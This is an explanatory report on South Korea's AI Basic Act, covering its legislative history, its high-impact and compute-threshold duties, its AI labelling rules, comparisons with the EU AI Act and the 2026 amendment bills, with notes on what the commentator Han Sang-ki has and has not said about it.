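# Han Sang-ki's commentary on Korea's AI Basic Act

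## Han Sang-ki and the law he comments on

South Korea's AI Basic Act (인공지능 기본법), in full the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust, supports the country's AI industry and places duties on companies that develop AI or build products on it. The National Assembly passed it in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. These duties apply mainly to generative AI, very large models, and "high-impact" AI, meaning systems in areas such as public services where a bad decision can seriously affect someone's life, safety or basic rights.

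Han Sang-ki (한상기) is a Korean technology analyst and author who writes on trustworthy AI and AI policy. There is no known column, interview, talk or book passage in which he discusses the AI Basic Act, though he may have done so. For now, the arguments for and against the Act have to come from lawyers, officials and researchers who are known to have made them.

### Han's books and what they can tell us

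Han's best-documented work is a pair of books with Ha Jung-woo, an AI researcher who spent years at the Korean internet company Naver. In the first, *AI War* (2023), Han interviews Ha, who at the time ran the AI Innovation Center at Naver's cloud business. The publisher introduces Han as one of Korea's first generation of AI researchers, who studied the subject in the 1980s and lived through an "AI winter", a period when money and interest left the field. The conversation starts with the Turing test and moves on to ChatGPT, Korean industry sector by sector, and what the government should and shouldn't do. Because Han asks the questions, the book reveals more about what he thought worth asking than about his own views.

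One passage shows the problem. It describes the 1975 meeting at Asilomar, California, where genetic engineers agreed to pause their research until they had safety guidelines, and the 23 principles for AI that experts announced at the same place in 2017. It ends with the question of whether current AI development follows such guidelines and complies with privacy law such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. This sounds like Han, since he was asking the questions, but the publisher's extract doesn't name the speaker. Even if the question is his, asking whether developers follow existing rules doesn't show that he wanted a new statute.

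The sequel, *AI War 2.0*, came out on 30 June 2025 under both names. By then Ha had joined the new government as its first senior secretary for AI future planning, where he works directly on Korean AI policy. The publisher advertises his remarks as a guide to where that policy is heading. A reader who credits Han with one of Ha's opinions could therefore present a government official's view as an outside analyst's.

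Two of the published extracts touch on regulation. In one, an author discusses Claude 4, the first release for which the American company Anthropic activated a stricter tier of safeguards, because of concerns that included biological weapons. The author expects that people may increasingly want governments or international organisations, rather than companies, to manage how such systems are used. In the other, an author calls the Biden administration's AI regulations somewhat strict. Neither extract names its speaker. The first would make Han look like a cautious supporter of public oversight and the second like a sceptic, but there is no good reason to attribute either to him.

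*AI War* appeared seventeen months before the Act passed, so at most it could have dealt with earlier proposals. *AI War 2.0* appeared after the Act had passed, but before the government had drafted the detailed rules under it and nearly seven months before anyone had to comply. Neither book could therefore assess how the law works in practice. The chapters of *AI War 2.0* cover safety inspections, open-source models that nobody controls, and the struggle for dominance that the authors see behind regulation, but no chapter title mentions the Act.

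Han is also often said to have a role at TechFrontier (테크프론티어) and to have written a book titled 신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능, or "Trustworthy AI". Both are likely but not certain, because the publisher's introductions to the *AI War* books mention neither and other people share his name. How he defines trustworthy AI, whether he thinks it needs rules, and why, remain unknown. The Act also has "trust" in its title, but when the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) announced its passage, the ministry used the word as a heading for the measures on high-impact and generative AI. Researchers often use "trustworthy" much more broadly, for systems that are fair, reliable and explainable, so the book's title would not show whether he supports the Act.

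### From nineteen bills to one Act

The Asia Business Daily's *Kwon Chil-seung, Democratic Party Lawmaker Who Proposed the 'AI Basic Act'* recounts how an earlier bill failed in the previous National Assembly, even as ChatGPT was driving up interest in AI. Members could not agree on principles such as permitting AI products first and regulating them afterwards. Permit-first rules let companies launch without waiting for approval, but they shift more of the risk of a mistake to the public, who may be harmed before the regulator acts.

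The next Assembly started over, and its members had introduced six bills by August 2024. The eventual Act combined nineteen bills. According to the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), five came from members of the party then in government, twelve from the opposition, and two from the parties jointly. One of the opposition sponsors, Lee Hae-min, later recommended *AI War 2.0*, but this is weak evidence that either Lee or the book endorses the Act.

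The Assembly passed the combined bill on 26 December 2024. Shin & Kim's *National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act* (2024) explained that the president then had fifteen days from receiving the bill to send it back. There was no veto, and the government promulgated the Act (formally published it as law) on 21 January 2025, giving companies a year to prepare.

Shin & Kim describe Korea as the second in the world to pass a comprehensive AI framework, after the European Union, while Lee (2025), in *South Korea's Evolving AI Regulations*, calls it the first nation to do so. The two descriptions are compatible because the EU is not a nation. ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington, credits Korea in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) with being the first country to combine national strategy, industrial promotion and regulation in a single AI statute. The law's provisions cover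 general principles, government bodies, support for research and industry, ethics and trustworthiness.

Law normally trails technology, but Yang Seung-yeop (양승엽) gives two reasons why governments have legislated early on AI in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (2025), a study of what the Act leaves undone in social security. Governments want to promote the industry for the sake of growth, and they also worry about unprecedented harms that might be hard to undo. Yang distinguishes a European style of AI law, which stresses basic rights, from an American one, which centres on industry, and sees the Korean Act as a mixture that leans toward industry.

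ITIF has the opposite worry, that blunt regulatory mandates will undermine the Act's strengths. The two readings can be reconciled, since a statute can lean toward promotion overall and still contain badly designed duties. Yang is describing the balance of the whole law, while ITIF is judging the quality of one part.

The Act's text has also changed since 2024. The version that the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) now administers was promulgated on 20 January 2026, two days before the Act came into force. On the day the Act passed, the ministry described a National Artificial Intelligence Commission, but Article 7 now provides for a Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy. Some amendments took effect in January 2026 and others in July, so the date of any opinion on "the AI Basic Act" matters. A critic writing in early 2025 could read the Act as passed, but had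 no draft decree, amendments or experience of enforcement to consider.

### Act, decree and guideline

Much of the argument about the Act concerns documents that rank below it. Only the National Assembly can pass or amend an Act. An enforcement decree (시행령) is a regulation that the president issues to fill in matters the Act has delegated. It binds companies just as the Act does, but it has to stay within that delegation, and the government can revise it without a vote in the Assembly.

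The list of high-impact areas shows how the delegation works. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, an English translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, includes the assessment of school pupils in the list. The list ends with a catch-all for other areas that significantly affect life, physical safety and basic rights, as a presidential decree may specify. Because the Assembly wrote the named areas into the law itself, the government can add to them by decree but cannot use a decree to remove pupil assessment.

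The Ministry of Science and ICT drafted the decree in autumn 2025, and the decree took effect on the same day as the Act, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Companies therefore had a year to study the Act but only a few months to study the decree's details, including the training computation threshold above which a model counts as high-performance AI.

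Guidelines rank lowest. In them, the ministry explains how it reads the Act and the decree, often with examples. They do not normally create new legal duties, and a court can disagree with them. Companies still tend to follow them because the ministry that writes them also enforces the law.

The remedy for a complaint depends on which of these ranks it concerns. The government can raise the computation threshold on its own by issuing a new decree, but removing the separate category for large models would require the Assembly to amend the Act. If the only problem is that a provision is unclear, a better guideline might be enough.

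### Operators, users and affected people

The Act binds "AI business operators", which Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026) divides into companies that develop AI and companies that use it in their business. Under the Act, the second group means companies that offer customers a product or service built on someone else's AI. Foreign firms may also be covered. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, advises American companies to assess their compliance before launching AI products in Korea, especially if they offer generative, high-impact or large-scale advanced systems.

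A "user" is a person or organisation that receives an AI product or service. The Korean word for a user (이용자) is easy to confuse with the word for the second kind of operator (이용사업자), because they share the root "use". An "affected person" is someone whose life, safety or basic rights an AI system significantly affects, whether or not that person uses it.

Suppose one company trains a language model, a second builds an essay-grading service on it, and a school buys the service to mark pupils' work. Both companies are AI business operators, the first as the developer and the second as the provider of the service. The school is a user. A pupil whose marks depend on the system can count as an affected person even if they never log in to it or know it exists.

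The school is a difficult case because it chooses the system, decides how much weight to give the grades and deals with the pupil face to face, yet simply receiving the service does not make it an operator. An operator can therefore fully meet a duty to inform users by telling the school, even if nobody tells the pupil.

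## Which AI systems face extra duties

Han is not known to have commented on the Act's definition of high-impact AI. Sangchul Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, gives a detailed critique in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026). Park argues that the ministry used guidelines to narrow a badly drafted law, and that the law now protects the wrong people. Park is also a participant in the dispute. He has written against EU-style regulation since 2023 and has sat on the presidential council that told the ministry to amend the Act.

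### The two-part test

A system counts as high-impact only if it operates in an area on the Act's list and could significantly affect or endanger people's life, physical safety or basic rights. A hospital chatbot that gives directions to the car park may work in a listed area, but it would not count because it poses little danger. A companion chatbot that deepens a teenager's depression could endanger a life, but it would not count either because companionship is not on the list.

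Translations differ on how probable the effect must be. CSET's version covers systems with "the potential" to have a significant impact, while Park describes them as "likely" to have one. The Korean phrase (우려가 있는) means roughly that there is reason to worry, which is closer to CSET's version and sets a fairly low threshold.

Earlier drafts used the EU's term, "high-risk AI". The Assembly's science committee switched to "high-impact" while merging the nineteen bills. Park traces the new term to a Canadian bill that lapsed in January 2025. It suits lending and hiring better, since a rejected loan can change someone's life without putting anybody in danger.

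The Act names ten areas. On the day it took effect, the ministry published a guideline on which systems in each area count. Park's summary of it shows how much narrower it is than the statute:

| Area named in the Act | What the ministry's guideline counts |
|---|---|
| Energy supply | Fully automated electricity supply |
| Drinking water production | Fully automated water supply |
| Health care provision | Services in which medical staff cannot actively intervene |
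| Medical devices | Devices in the highest risk class |
| Nuclear materials and facilities | Certain nuclear facilities |
| Biometric data in criminal investigations and arrests | Certain uses |
| Judgments that significantly affect someone's rights or duties, such as hiring and lending | Fully automated hiring; certain loan reviews that AI significantly affects |
| Transport | Self-driving cars at Level 4 and above, self-navigating ships and aircraft, trains, and certain facilities |
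| Public bodies' decisions, such as eligibility for services | Certain fully automated decisions on eligibility, ranking and cost |
| Assessment of pupils | Level tests, student records and exams in primary and secondary schools |

The recurring condition is full automation. Most systems that affect people's rights fall outside the category if a person reviews the AI system's output and then makes the decision. This is a reasonable way to identify unsupervised systems, but it depends on the reviewer actually checking the output. A recruiter who approves two hundred rankings in an hour formally makes the decision but has little influence on it.

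In January 2026 the ministry said that few systems currently qualify other than Level 4 cars, which can drive themselves under set conditions without a person ready to take over. It described the rules as preparation for future risks. The list is surprisingly short, given that a loan review or a school exam does not have to be fully automated to count, according to Park's summary.

The enforcement decree was supposed to clarify the criteria, according to Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment*, which covered the November 2025 draft. There was still room for interpretation when the Act took effect, the Korean news site Bizhankook reported in *World's First 'AI Framework Act' Goes Into Full Effect*. The decree also exempts operators of digital medical products, nuclear power facilities, self-driving cars and self-navigating ships from some or all of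 the high-impact duties if they comply with the laws of their own sector. The ministry's main example of high-impact AI is therefore at least partly exempt.

### Confirmation and duties

Article 33 requires an operator to check whether a product is high-impact before offering it, and the ministry's guidelines assign this check to the developer. An operator that is unsure may ask the ministry, which must answer and can consult an expert committee first. Asking is optional, so a company with a borderline product can decide for itself that the rules don't apply, and the ministry may not find out until something goes wrong.

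Under Article 34, the operator of a high-impact system must:

- run a risk management plan
- plan how to explain the system's results, the main criteria behind them and the data it learned from, as far as is technically feasible
- run a plan to protect users
- put people in charge of overseeing the system
- keep documents that show it has done these things

The presidential council can add measures. The ministry publishes the details and may recommend that operators follow them. An operator that has already taken equivalent measures recognised by the decree counts as compliant.

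Park objects that this list treats a loan model and a train control system alike. A rejected borrower needs to know the criteria for the decision, whereas the safety of a train depends on things like test procedures and incident logs. Oversight also differs, because a loan officer can look at each case before deciding, but an engineer watching an automated railway can only step in when something looks wrong. Park would make the lender responsible for checking individual loans and the railway system's developer responsible for emergency intervention.

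Article 35 adds an impact assessment, a study of how a product might affect people's basic rights. The operator only has to "endeavor" to carry one out before offering the product, and the ministry cannot fine an operator that doesn't. The main incentive is public procurement, because state agencies must give priority consideration to assessed products.

An assessment must also consider "AI-vulnerable" groups, which the Act defines as people who have difficulty using AI products and services. A draft decree of May 2026 would add job-seekers to these groups, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). The ministry proposed this because some people have little access to expensive, powerful AI services, not because employers screen them. Still, the change could require anyone assessing a hiring tool to consider applicants specifically.

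### A CV-screening tool

A CV-scoring tool that a vendor sells to an employer appears to meet the statutory test, because hiring is a listed area and a rejection can significantly affect someone's rights. Under the guideline, though, the tool is high-impact only if the hiring is fully automated. If the tool ranks the candidates and a recruiter chooses among them, the vendor probably has no high-impact duties. The answer is less clear if the tool rejects half the applicants by itself and people interview the rest, because the process is fully automated for the rejected applicants but not as a whole.

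If the tool counts as high-impact, the ministry's guidelines set out each party's duties, and Park works through a nearly identical case. The vendor is both kinds of operator because it develops the system and supplies a product based on it. It must manage risks, prepare explanations, test and monitor the tool, arrange human oversight, keep records and try to carry out the impact assessment. A startup that resells the tool unchanged also becomes an operator, with many of the same duties. The employer is a user, like the school with its essay-grading service, so it has no duties under these rules and is the party the vendor must protect. The applicant is an affected person.

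This gives the vendor jobs it is badly placed to do. It normally never meets the applicants, and to assess the effects it has to guess how its customers will use the scores. The employer already knows all of this. A small reseller has even less control over what happens, so Park considers its duties excessive.

Whether the employer avoids these duties depends on how the Act defines the second kind of operator, which is one that provides AI products or services by using a developer's AI. The ministry emphasizes "provides", and an employer that screens its own applicants isn't providing anyone with an AI product. Park focuses on "using" and points out that lawmakers modelled the Act on the EU's, which places duties on companies that use AI in their work. The ministry's reading seems closer to the wording of the definition, while Park's fits the law's purpose better. A judge could still agree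 with Park and impose duties on employers that the ministry says they don't have.

The Act does little directly for the rejected applicant. The vendor's notices and protection plan are for users, and only the impact assessment specifically concerns people in the applicant's position. The guidelines go beyond the Act by recommending that vendors consider affected people in their protection plans and gather their opinions every three or six months. Park sees no basis in the statute for asking this of developers.

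Data protection law gives the applicant more protection. Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act covers decisions that a fully automated system makes about a person, and Yang describes it as guaranteeing a right to consent and a right to know. An applicant whom the tool rejected on its own could use it to ask the employer for an explanation and, in some cases, to refuse the decision. But a recruiter's involvement can take the decision outside Article 37-2 and the tool outside the high-impact category, so an applicant whom a recruiter rejects because of the tool's ranking may have neither protection.

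Article 37-2 also excludes automatic decisions by government authorities, as the extract in Chambers and Partners' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* shows. In September 2026, Cha Ji-ho and eleven other lawmakers introduced a bill that could fill part of this gap. According to ZDNet Korea's *국회, 'AI기본사회법' 발의* (2026), the bill focuses on public services and would let people ask for an explanation or review of AI decisions. It would probably do little for job applicants rejected by private employers.

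### Very large models

Article 32 imposes safety duties on high-performance AI, whatever its purpose, when a system meets three conditions. The total computation used to train it must reach a level that the decree sets, currently 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic calculations such as multiplications). It must use state-of-the-art technology, and its risks must be serious enough to have broad and significant effects on life, physical safety or basic rights. The developer must then identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and report the results to the ministry.

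Park wrote in early 2026 that no Korean model had reached the threshold and that only a few American ones probably had. Park based this on estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, which put the training computation of two 2025 models, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5, at 5 × 10²⁶ and 3.8 × 10²⁶ operations. Outside estimates of training computation can be well off, and the other two conditions call for judgement. Some models have probably crossed the computation threshold, but it is uncertain whether Korea's safety duties apply to any of them.

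ITIF objects to computation thresholds altogether. In its Korean-language report, it expects them, along with labelling rules and high-impact designation, to create paperwork without making companies more accountable. It would prefer standards for how well systems perform. Park argues more narrowly that a threshold based on training computation alone can miss capable systems, because AI systems increasingly gain ability from computation they use while working on a task.

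Thresholds are practical because a developer knows before releasing a model how much computation it has used, whereas a performance standard needs tests that somebody has to design and keep up to date. The decree's extra conditions can exempt a large model that poses little risk, but they don't solve the problem Park describes, because a dangerous model below the threshold is still not covered.

### How the EU draws the lines

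The EU's threshold for large models is a tenth of Korea's. Article 51 of its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training computation exceeds 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that level. A general-purpose model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would normally face extra safety duties in Europe but not under Korea's Article 32. Korea's rule is broader in one respect, because it covers AI systems in general rather than only general-purpose models.

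The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act* (2025) describes Korea's classification of AI uses as simpler than the EU's four levels. The EU bans some practices, regulates high-risk systems heavily, places lighter transparency duties on others and leaves the rest alone. The Korean Act bans no uses of AI, although civic groups such as the lawyers' association Minbyun had campaigned for prohibitions. The EU's high-risk list and the Korean list both cover infrastructure, education, hiring, credit, public services and police work, but the EU's also includes migration, courts and elections, which the Korean Act does not name.

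The vendor's CV tool would face stricter rules in Europe. The EU list expressly includes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, and such software generally stays on the list even if a recruiter makes the final decision. The employer also has duties, including overseeing the system and telling applicants about it. A rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain AI's role in the decision. However, the EU's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, about six months after Korea's, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them by up to sixteen months.

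### Proposals to change the scope

In its National AI Action Plan, the presidential council instructs the ministry to rewrite the Act to protect affected people instead of users, and to divide duties more clearly among developers, distributors and the companies that deploy AI. The plan would also take general-purpose models out of the high-impact category. The current guidelines are unclear on this point. If an employer pastes CVs into an ordinary chatbot, for example, the chatbot's developer cannot be sure whether it has high-impact duties.

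The plan matches Park's position on most of this, but it isn't independent support, because this part of the plan was based on a draft by a subcommittee that Park chaired. Park's own proposals would also place few duties on private employers at first. Employers would have to tell applicants that they use AI, but the duty to carry out impact assessments could start with public bodies alone.

Some lawmakers want the Act to cover more. In *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (2026), An Se-jun (안세준) of the news site iNews24 counted nine amendment bills introduced between 22 June and 3 August 2026. On 3 August, Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and nine colleagues proposed letting the state designate and manage "high-risk" models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Their bill would revive a term that the Assembly dropped in 2024, but give it a new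 meaning. The state could presumably designate a dangerous model even if its computation fell below the decree's threshold.

Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party and eleven colleagues proposed rules on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, often by operating other software. A company would have to set the limits of an agent's authority in advance and manage the risk of security failures or malfunctions when the agent connects to outside systems. Under the present Act, high-impact duties apply to an agent that books travel or moves files only if its work falls in a listed area.

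The bill closest to the CV example comes from Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party and ten colleagues. It would add AI that significantly influences how companies place workers, allocate tasks or manage staff. The EU's high-risk list already covers managing workers, while the Korean Act mentions hiring but not the management of workers afterwards. But the bill might change little by itself. The ministry could again decide that only fully automated decisions count. Under its current guideline, an employer that buys such a system would also still be a user with no duties.

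When An counted the nine bills in August, seven had gone to the Assembly's science committee and two were open for public comment. A study group on reforming the Act began drafting specific articles in September, and its agenda includes AI agents and "physical AI", such as robots, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수* (2026).

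## Telling people when AI is involved

Han has no known statement on AI notices, labels or watermarks. The rules on them began as a response to deepfakes, which are realistic fake pictures and recordings. In August 2024 the ministry announced that the AI Basic Act would require watermarks on content made with generative AI, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT to Promote Legislation on Generative AI Watermark*. Article 31 of the finished Act covers much else, including chatbots and document software, but it misses most deepfakes. As Park points out, ordinary people using AI tools make most of them, and the Act binds only AI business operators.

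### The three duties in Article 31

Operators must tell people in advance that a service uses AI, label what generative AI produces, and clearly disclose realistic fakes. These duties fall mainly on the company that supplies the AI service to its users, even if that company is abroad.

Operators must give users advance notice of any product or service that uses high-impact or generative AI. The enforcement decree lets them put this notice in the terms of use, on the screen, on the packaging, in the manual or on a sign at the premises. Park considers it uncertain whether such a general disclosure satisfies the Act's requirement to notify users beforehand. The doubt is reasonable, since hardly anyone reads terms of use.

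The output label applies to anything generative AI produces, including text. It can be something people see or hear, or a mark that only software can read. An operator that chooses the software-readable mark must also tell the user at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the output. Park reports that the chair of the Assembly's science committee had the ministry add this notice.

The deepfake label applies to sound, images and video that are hard to tell from the real thing. The operator must disclose this clearly to users, taking account of their age, physical abilities and social circumstances, so a hidden mark is not enough. In a guide for content companies, Shin & Kim explain that a video normally has to show the label throughout, while audio needs only a short statement at the start. Operators must still make the disclosure for artistic or creative works, but they can do so at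 a different time from the work itself or in a non-visible form, so that it doesn't spoil the experience.

Shin & Kim list two general exemptions that can remove all or part of the notice and labelling duties. One applies when the use of AI is already apparent, for example from the product's name or the output itself. The other applies when a company uses AI solely for its own internal business.

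The ministry's guidelines distinguish between output that stays inside the service and output that the user downloads or shares, which Article 31 does not do. Operators have a lot of freedom in the first case, as Asia Business Daily's *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled?* describes. A chatbot can display a logo, and a game can identify an AI character by its name. A document-drafting tool needs a notice before use but no label on each draft. Once the user downloads or shares the output, the file itself must carry the label, for example in the header of a text file or the comments in a program.

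This distinction makes the law more useful because someone who uses an image generator already knows that the picture is artificial, but a person who receives it later may not. The ministry reached this version after about four months of feedback, and Chambers' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry* reports that the ministry revised the transparency guidelines more than any of its other guidelines.

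### How labels get lost

People can read a visible label without special software, but Park notes that anyone can remove it by cropping the picture or trimming the clip. An audio label is especially easy to lose, because sharing only the middle of a recording cuts out the opening statement.

Metadata is information that a file stores alongside the picture or sound, like the date on a digital photo. It can record which tool made an image, and copying the file normally preserves it. But a screenshot creates a new file without that metadata, and many apps remove metadata from uploaded pictures.

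An invisible watermark is a faint pattern in the pixels or sound. It can survive a screenshot, but heavy compression or editing may make it too weak for software to detect. The viewer also needs a detector that recognises that particular watermark, so Park argues that developers and platforms have to agree on shared technical specifications. In *콘텐츠 진위성에 관한 개요*, its overview of content authenticity, the Business Software Alliance (BSA), an industry association, also recommends digital fingerprints. With fingerprinting, software identifies a file by comparing it with a stored record. This works without a mark in the file, but somebody has to have recorded the original first.

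Park would abolish the requirement for visible watermarks because they are easy to remove, and would let developers and platforms organise invisible marking and detection between themselves. The ministry defends watermarks as a minimum safeguard against the misuse of deepfakes. Cropping is a serious problem when someone wants to deceive, but many people who repost a clip have no reason to remove its watermark. A visible label is also the only kind most viewers can use until phones and platforms routinely check for hidden marks. That is a good reason to keep visible labels on realistic fakes, but a weaker reason to require them on a cartoon or a meeting summary, where the decree already allows a hidden mark.

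### A film scene made with AI

Suppose a film studio uses a generative tool to make an actor look thirty years younger. Shin & Kim describe almost exactly this example from the ministry's guidelines. One company develops the face-changing model, and another uses it to sell a "de-aging" service to film producers. Both are AI business operators with transparency duties. The studio has no such duty because it offers the public a film, not an AI product, which makes it a user. The streaming platform that shows the film has no duty either.

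The service provider must tell the studio that its service uses AI. It must also label the finished clip. The deepfake rule applies because the younger face looks real. The label can be unobtrusive, since the clip is part of a creative work.

The studio then cuts the clip, adjusts the colours and combines it with the rest of the film in a new file. This can remove any logo or metadata. Article 31 does not require the studio to preserve or replace the label, and Shin & Kim see no legal basis for penalising anyone other than an operator for removing one. Viewers may therefore not learn that AI was used unless the studio mentions it in the credits.

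Korean films already combine AI with live action. Shin (2026), in *Let's Create Guidelines for AI Use*, gives the example of *Run to the West*, released in October 2025. Audiences expect illusions in a film, so a missing label may do little harm there. But Shin & Kim also classify a YouTuber who makes videos with OpenAI's video generator Sora as a user, and the same reasoning would probably cover an advertiser who invents a doctor to recommend a supplement. Shin & Kim mention a separate bill, an amendment to the law on information networks, that would require those who publish advertisements to label them.

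Much depends on how the ministry reads the law. In May 2025, for example, the National Assembly Research Service, which advises lawmakers, thought that a game using generative AI would probably count as an AI product, according to Shin & Kim, so its publisher would probably have to give notices and labels. The later guidelines focus on games in which players interact with AI or the AI generates content during play. A game with finished, AI-drawn scenery now looks more like the film, but a virtual singer who uses AI to chat with fans needs a label.

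The ministry distinguishes between AI that the public uses directly and AI whose output the public only sees. Companies can apply that test fairly easily, but it has little to do with who might be deceived. Players usually know that a game character is artificial, while someone watching a realistic video may not realize that AI made it.

### The EU's version

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generative systems already on the market until February 2027 to add machine-readable marks, so older tools may have a later deadline for that one duty. The Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are dated 20 July, thirteen days before the article took effect, so companies had little time to study them.

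Korean companies can fall under these rules even without an office in Europe. Kim Kyung-jin (金炅鎭), a Korean lawyer, opens a 2026 guide to the EU law, *歐盟人工智慧法解說書*, with a scene in which a company in Pangyo, near Seoul, learns that it is breaking European law by not telling European users that its customer-service chatbot is AI.

The main difference from Korea lies in what happens after a business has used an AI tool:

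| Situation | Korea's Article 31 | EU's Article 50 |
|---|---|---|
| A person talks to a chatbot | The operator tells the user | The chatbot's provider ensures that people know, unless it is obvious |
| A tool generates content that the user downloads | The operator adds a visible or audible label, or a hidden mark plus a notice | The tool's provider adds a machine-readable mark |
| A business publishes a deepfake it made with someone else's tool | The business has no duty | The business discloses that the content is artificial |
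| A business publishes AI-written text to inform the public on a matter of public interest | The business has no duty | The business discloses it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility |

In Europe, the film studio would probably have to disclose the de-aged face to its audience, though a line in the credits might be enough because the law makes allowances for artistic works. Even the EU's rule exempts people who make deepfakes for purely personal, non-professional purposes.

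Korea's rules are broader in other respects. Park observes that the advance notice covers every service using high-impact or generative AI, whereas Article 50 requires a notice mainly when a system interacts directly with people. Korea's definition of a deepfake also appears wider. The EU's covers content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events, while Korea's requires only that the content be hard to distinguish from reality. A realistic image of a street that doesn't exist could therefore meet the Korean definition more easily.

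### Drafting errors and industry's objections

Park identifies three mistakes in Article 31. The duties to label generative output and to disclose deepfakes largely overlap. The article requires operators to inform users, who usually know they are using AI, rather than the people the content might fool. It also leaves unclear what technical form a label should take.

Leaving the details to a decree seems reasonable, because watermarking technology changes quickly. The overlap between the two duties is untidy, but the decree distinguishes them by allowing hidden marks for ordinary output and requiring clear disclosure for deepfakes. The choice of whom to inform matters most, because the ministry cannot fully correct it by decree or guideline. The ministry can require a label on a downloaded file, but under its own reading of who counts as an operator, it can't make the studio keep that label.

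Industry groups have mostly argued about who should do the labelling and how much. CCIA (2025), a trade association for technology companies, asked the ministry to place the transparency duties on deployers instead of developers. There is a good case for this, because a developer whose model runs inside another company's app does not control what appears on the screen. But "deployer" can mean either the company that offers the app or, as in EU law, a business that uses AI in its own work. Only the EU meaning would help the film's audience, because only that meaning includes the studio.

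Jeong Ju-yeon (정주연), an administrative-law specialist at the startup network Startup Alliance, reports in *AI기본법 '표시의무', 현장은 무엇을 고민하는가* (2026) that companies broadly accept the purpose of labelling. They are less sure what counts as AI-generated, whether labels will remain on files as they are distributed, and who is responsible when several companies have handled a file. Jeong worries that a uniform rule could add to companies' work while doing little to protect users, because AI now helps with so much routine editing and conversion.

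In December 2025 the ministry said it would finalise the decree largely as drafted and rejected calls to suspend the duties (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). But it promised flexible enforcement, with a grace period for fines.

### The 2026 labelling bills

Two bills from the summer of 2026 address parts of these complaints. An reported that on 8 July, Kim Woo-young of the Democratic Party and sixteen colleagues proposed exempting content when AI only helped with simple editing, such as colour correction or generating a background.

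Colour correction is an easy case because it seldom changes what a viewer believes happened. A new background can change that completely, for instance by placing a politician at a rally they never attended. The EU exempts tools that assist with standard editing or that don't substantially alter the user's material or its meaning. A Korean exemption would be safer if it also depended on how much the edit changes the meaning, because a list of exempt editing functions would treat a plain studio backdrop and a fake rally alike.

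Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party proposed that developers add machine-readable marks and that companies offering services built on their models add labels users can recognise. This division would settle an uncertainty in the film example, where Shin & Kim list both companies as having transparency duties but also describe those duties as belonging to whoever delivers the service to the end user. Each company would also be able to do its part, because the developer can build a watermark into the model's output and the service provider controls what users see on screen.

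Ahn's division resembles the EU's but differs greatly in who must disclose a deepfake. In Europe, the business that publishes it must do so, while Ahn's bill would require this of the company offering the AI service. Under the ministry's current reading, the studio would remain a user and could release the film without a label. The developer's hidden mark might survive the editing, but a viewer would still need a detector to find it.

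## Promoting industry and enforcing the rules

Han is not known to have published a view on whether the Act strikes the right balance between promoting AI and regulating it. Lawmakers passed it almost unanimously, with 260 votes in favour, one against and three abstentions, according to ZDNet Korea. The serious disputes came later, when companies and civic groups began to work out what the duties would cost and how strictly the ministry would enforce them.

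The Act devotes more space to support than to duties. The Vietnamese legal journal *Pháp luật và Phát triển* lists fourteen articles on technology and industry, followed by ten on ethics and trustworthiness. This fits Yang's view that the Act leans toward industry, but counting articles is a crude measure. Companies' duties apply whatever the budget, but the amount of help they get depends on it, because many of the fourteen articles only allow the government to help, or require it to make plans.

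### What companies get

When the Act passed, the Ministry of Science and ICT highlighted support for research, training data and AI data centres. Under Article 15, the ministry is to promote the production and distribution of training data and run a system that supplies it. Other articles cover building test facilities, training specialists, helping companies expand abroad and creating clusters of AI companies and research centres.

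ITIF dislikes many of the Act's duties but considers these support measures well designed and a possible model for other countries. One exception is the priority for small and medium-sized companies, which ITIF fears could keep Korean firms from growing large enough to compete globally. That worry is more convincing for training leading language models, which is so expensive that money spread over many small companies might not pay for a single model. A small factory that wants AI to spot faulty parts, however, probably needs advice and a grant more than a large manufacturer does.

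An reported that in June 2026, Lee Hoon-ki of the Democratic Party and nine colleagues proposed writing into the Act that companies may use non-personal data to develop and train AI. Much non-personal text is copyrighted, so publishers would have good reason to look closely at the wording.

Public procurement is the newest form of support. Since 21 July 2026, public bodies have had to give priority consideration to AI products and services, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026). Shin & Kim explained in May that the ministry's draft decree created a procedure for confirming which products qualify. Lee Kwang-wook (이광욱), a lawyer who advises companies on new technology, points out in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (2026) that this is separate from asking the ministry whether a system is high-impact. A vendor of software that assesses benefit claims might therefore go through both procedures, one to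 help sell the product and the other to learn which duties apply to it.

Encouraging public bodies to buy AI also puts the data they hold at risk. On the day the procurement rule took effect, Chae Hyun-il of the Democratic Party and eleven colleagues introduced a bill that would require public bodies to review security before using AI, control what the systems can access and prevent leaks of public data.

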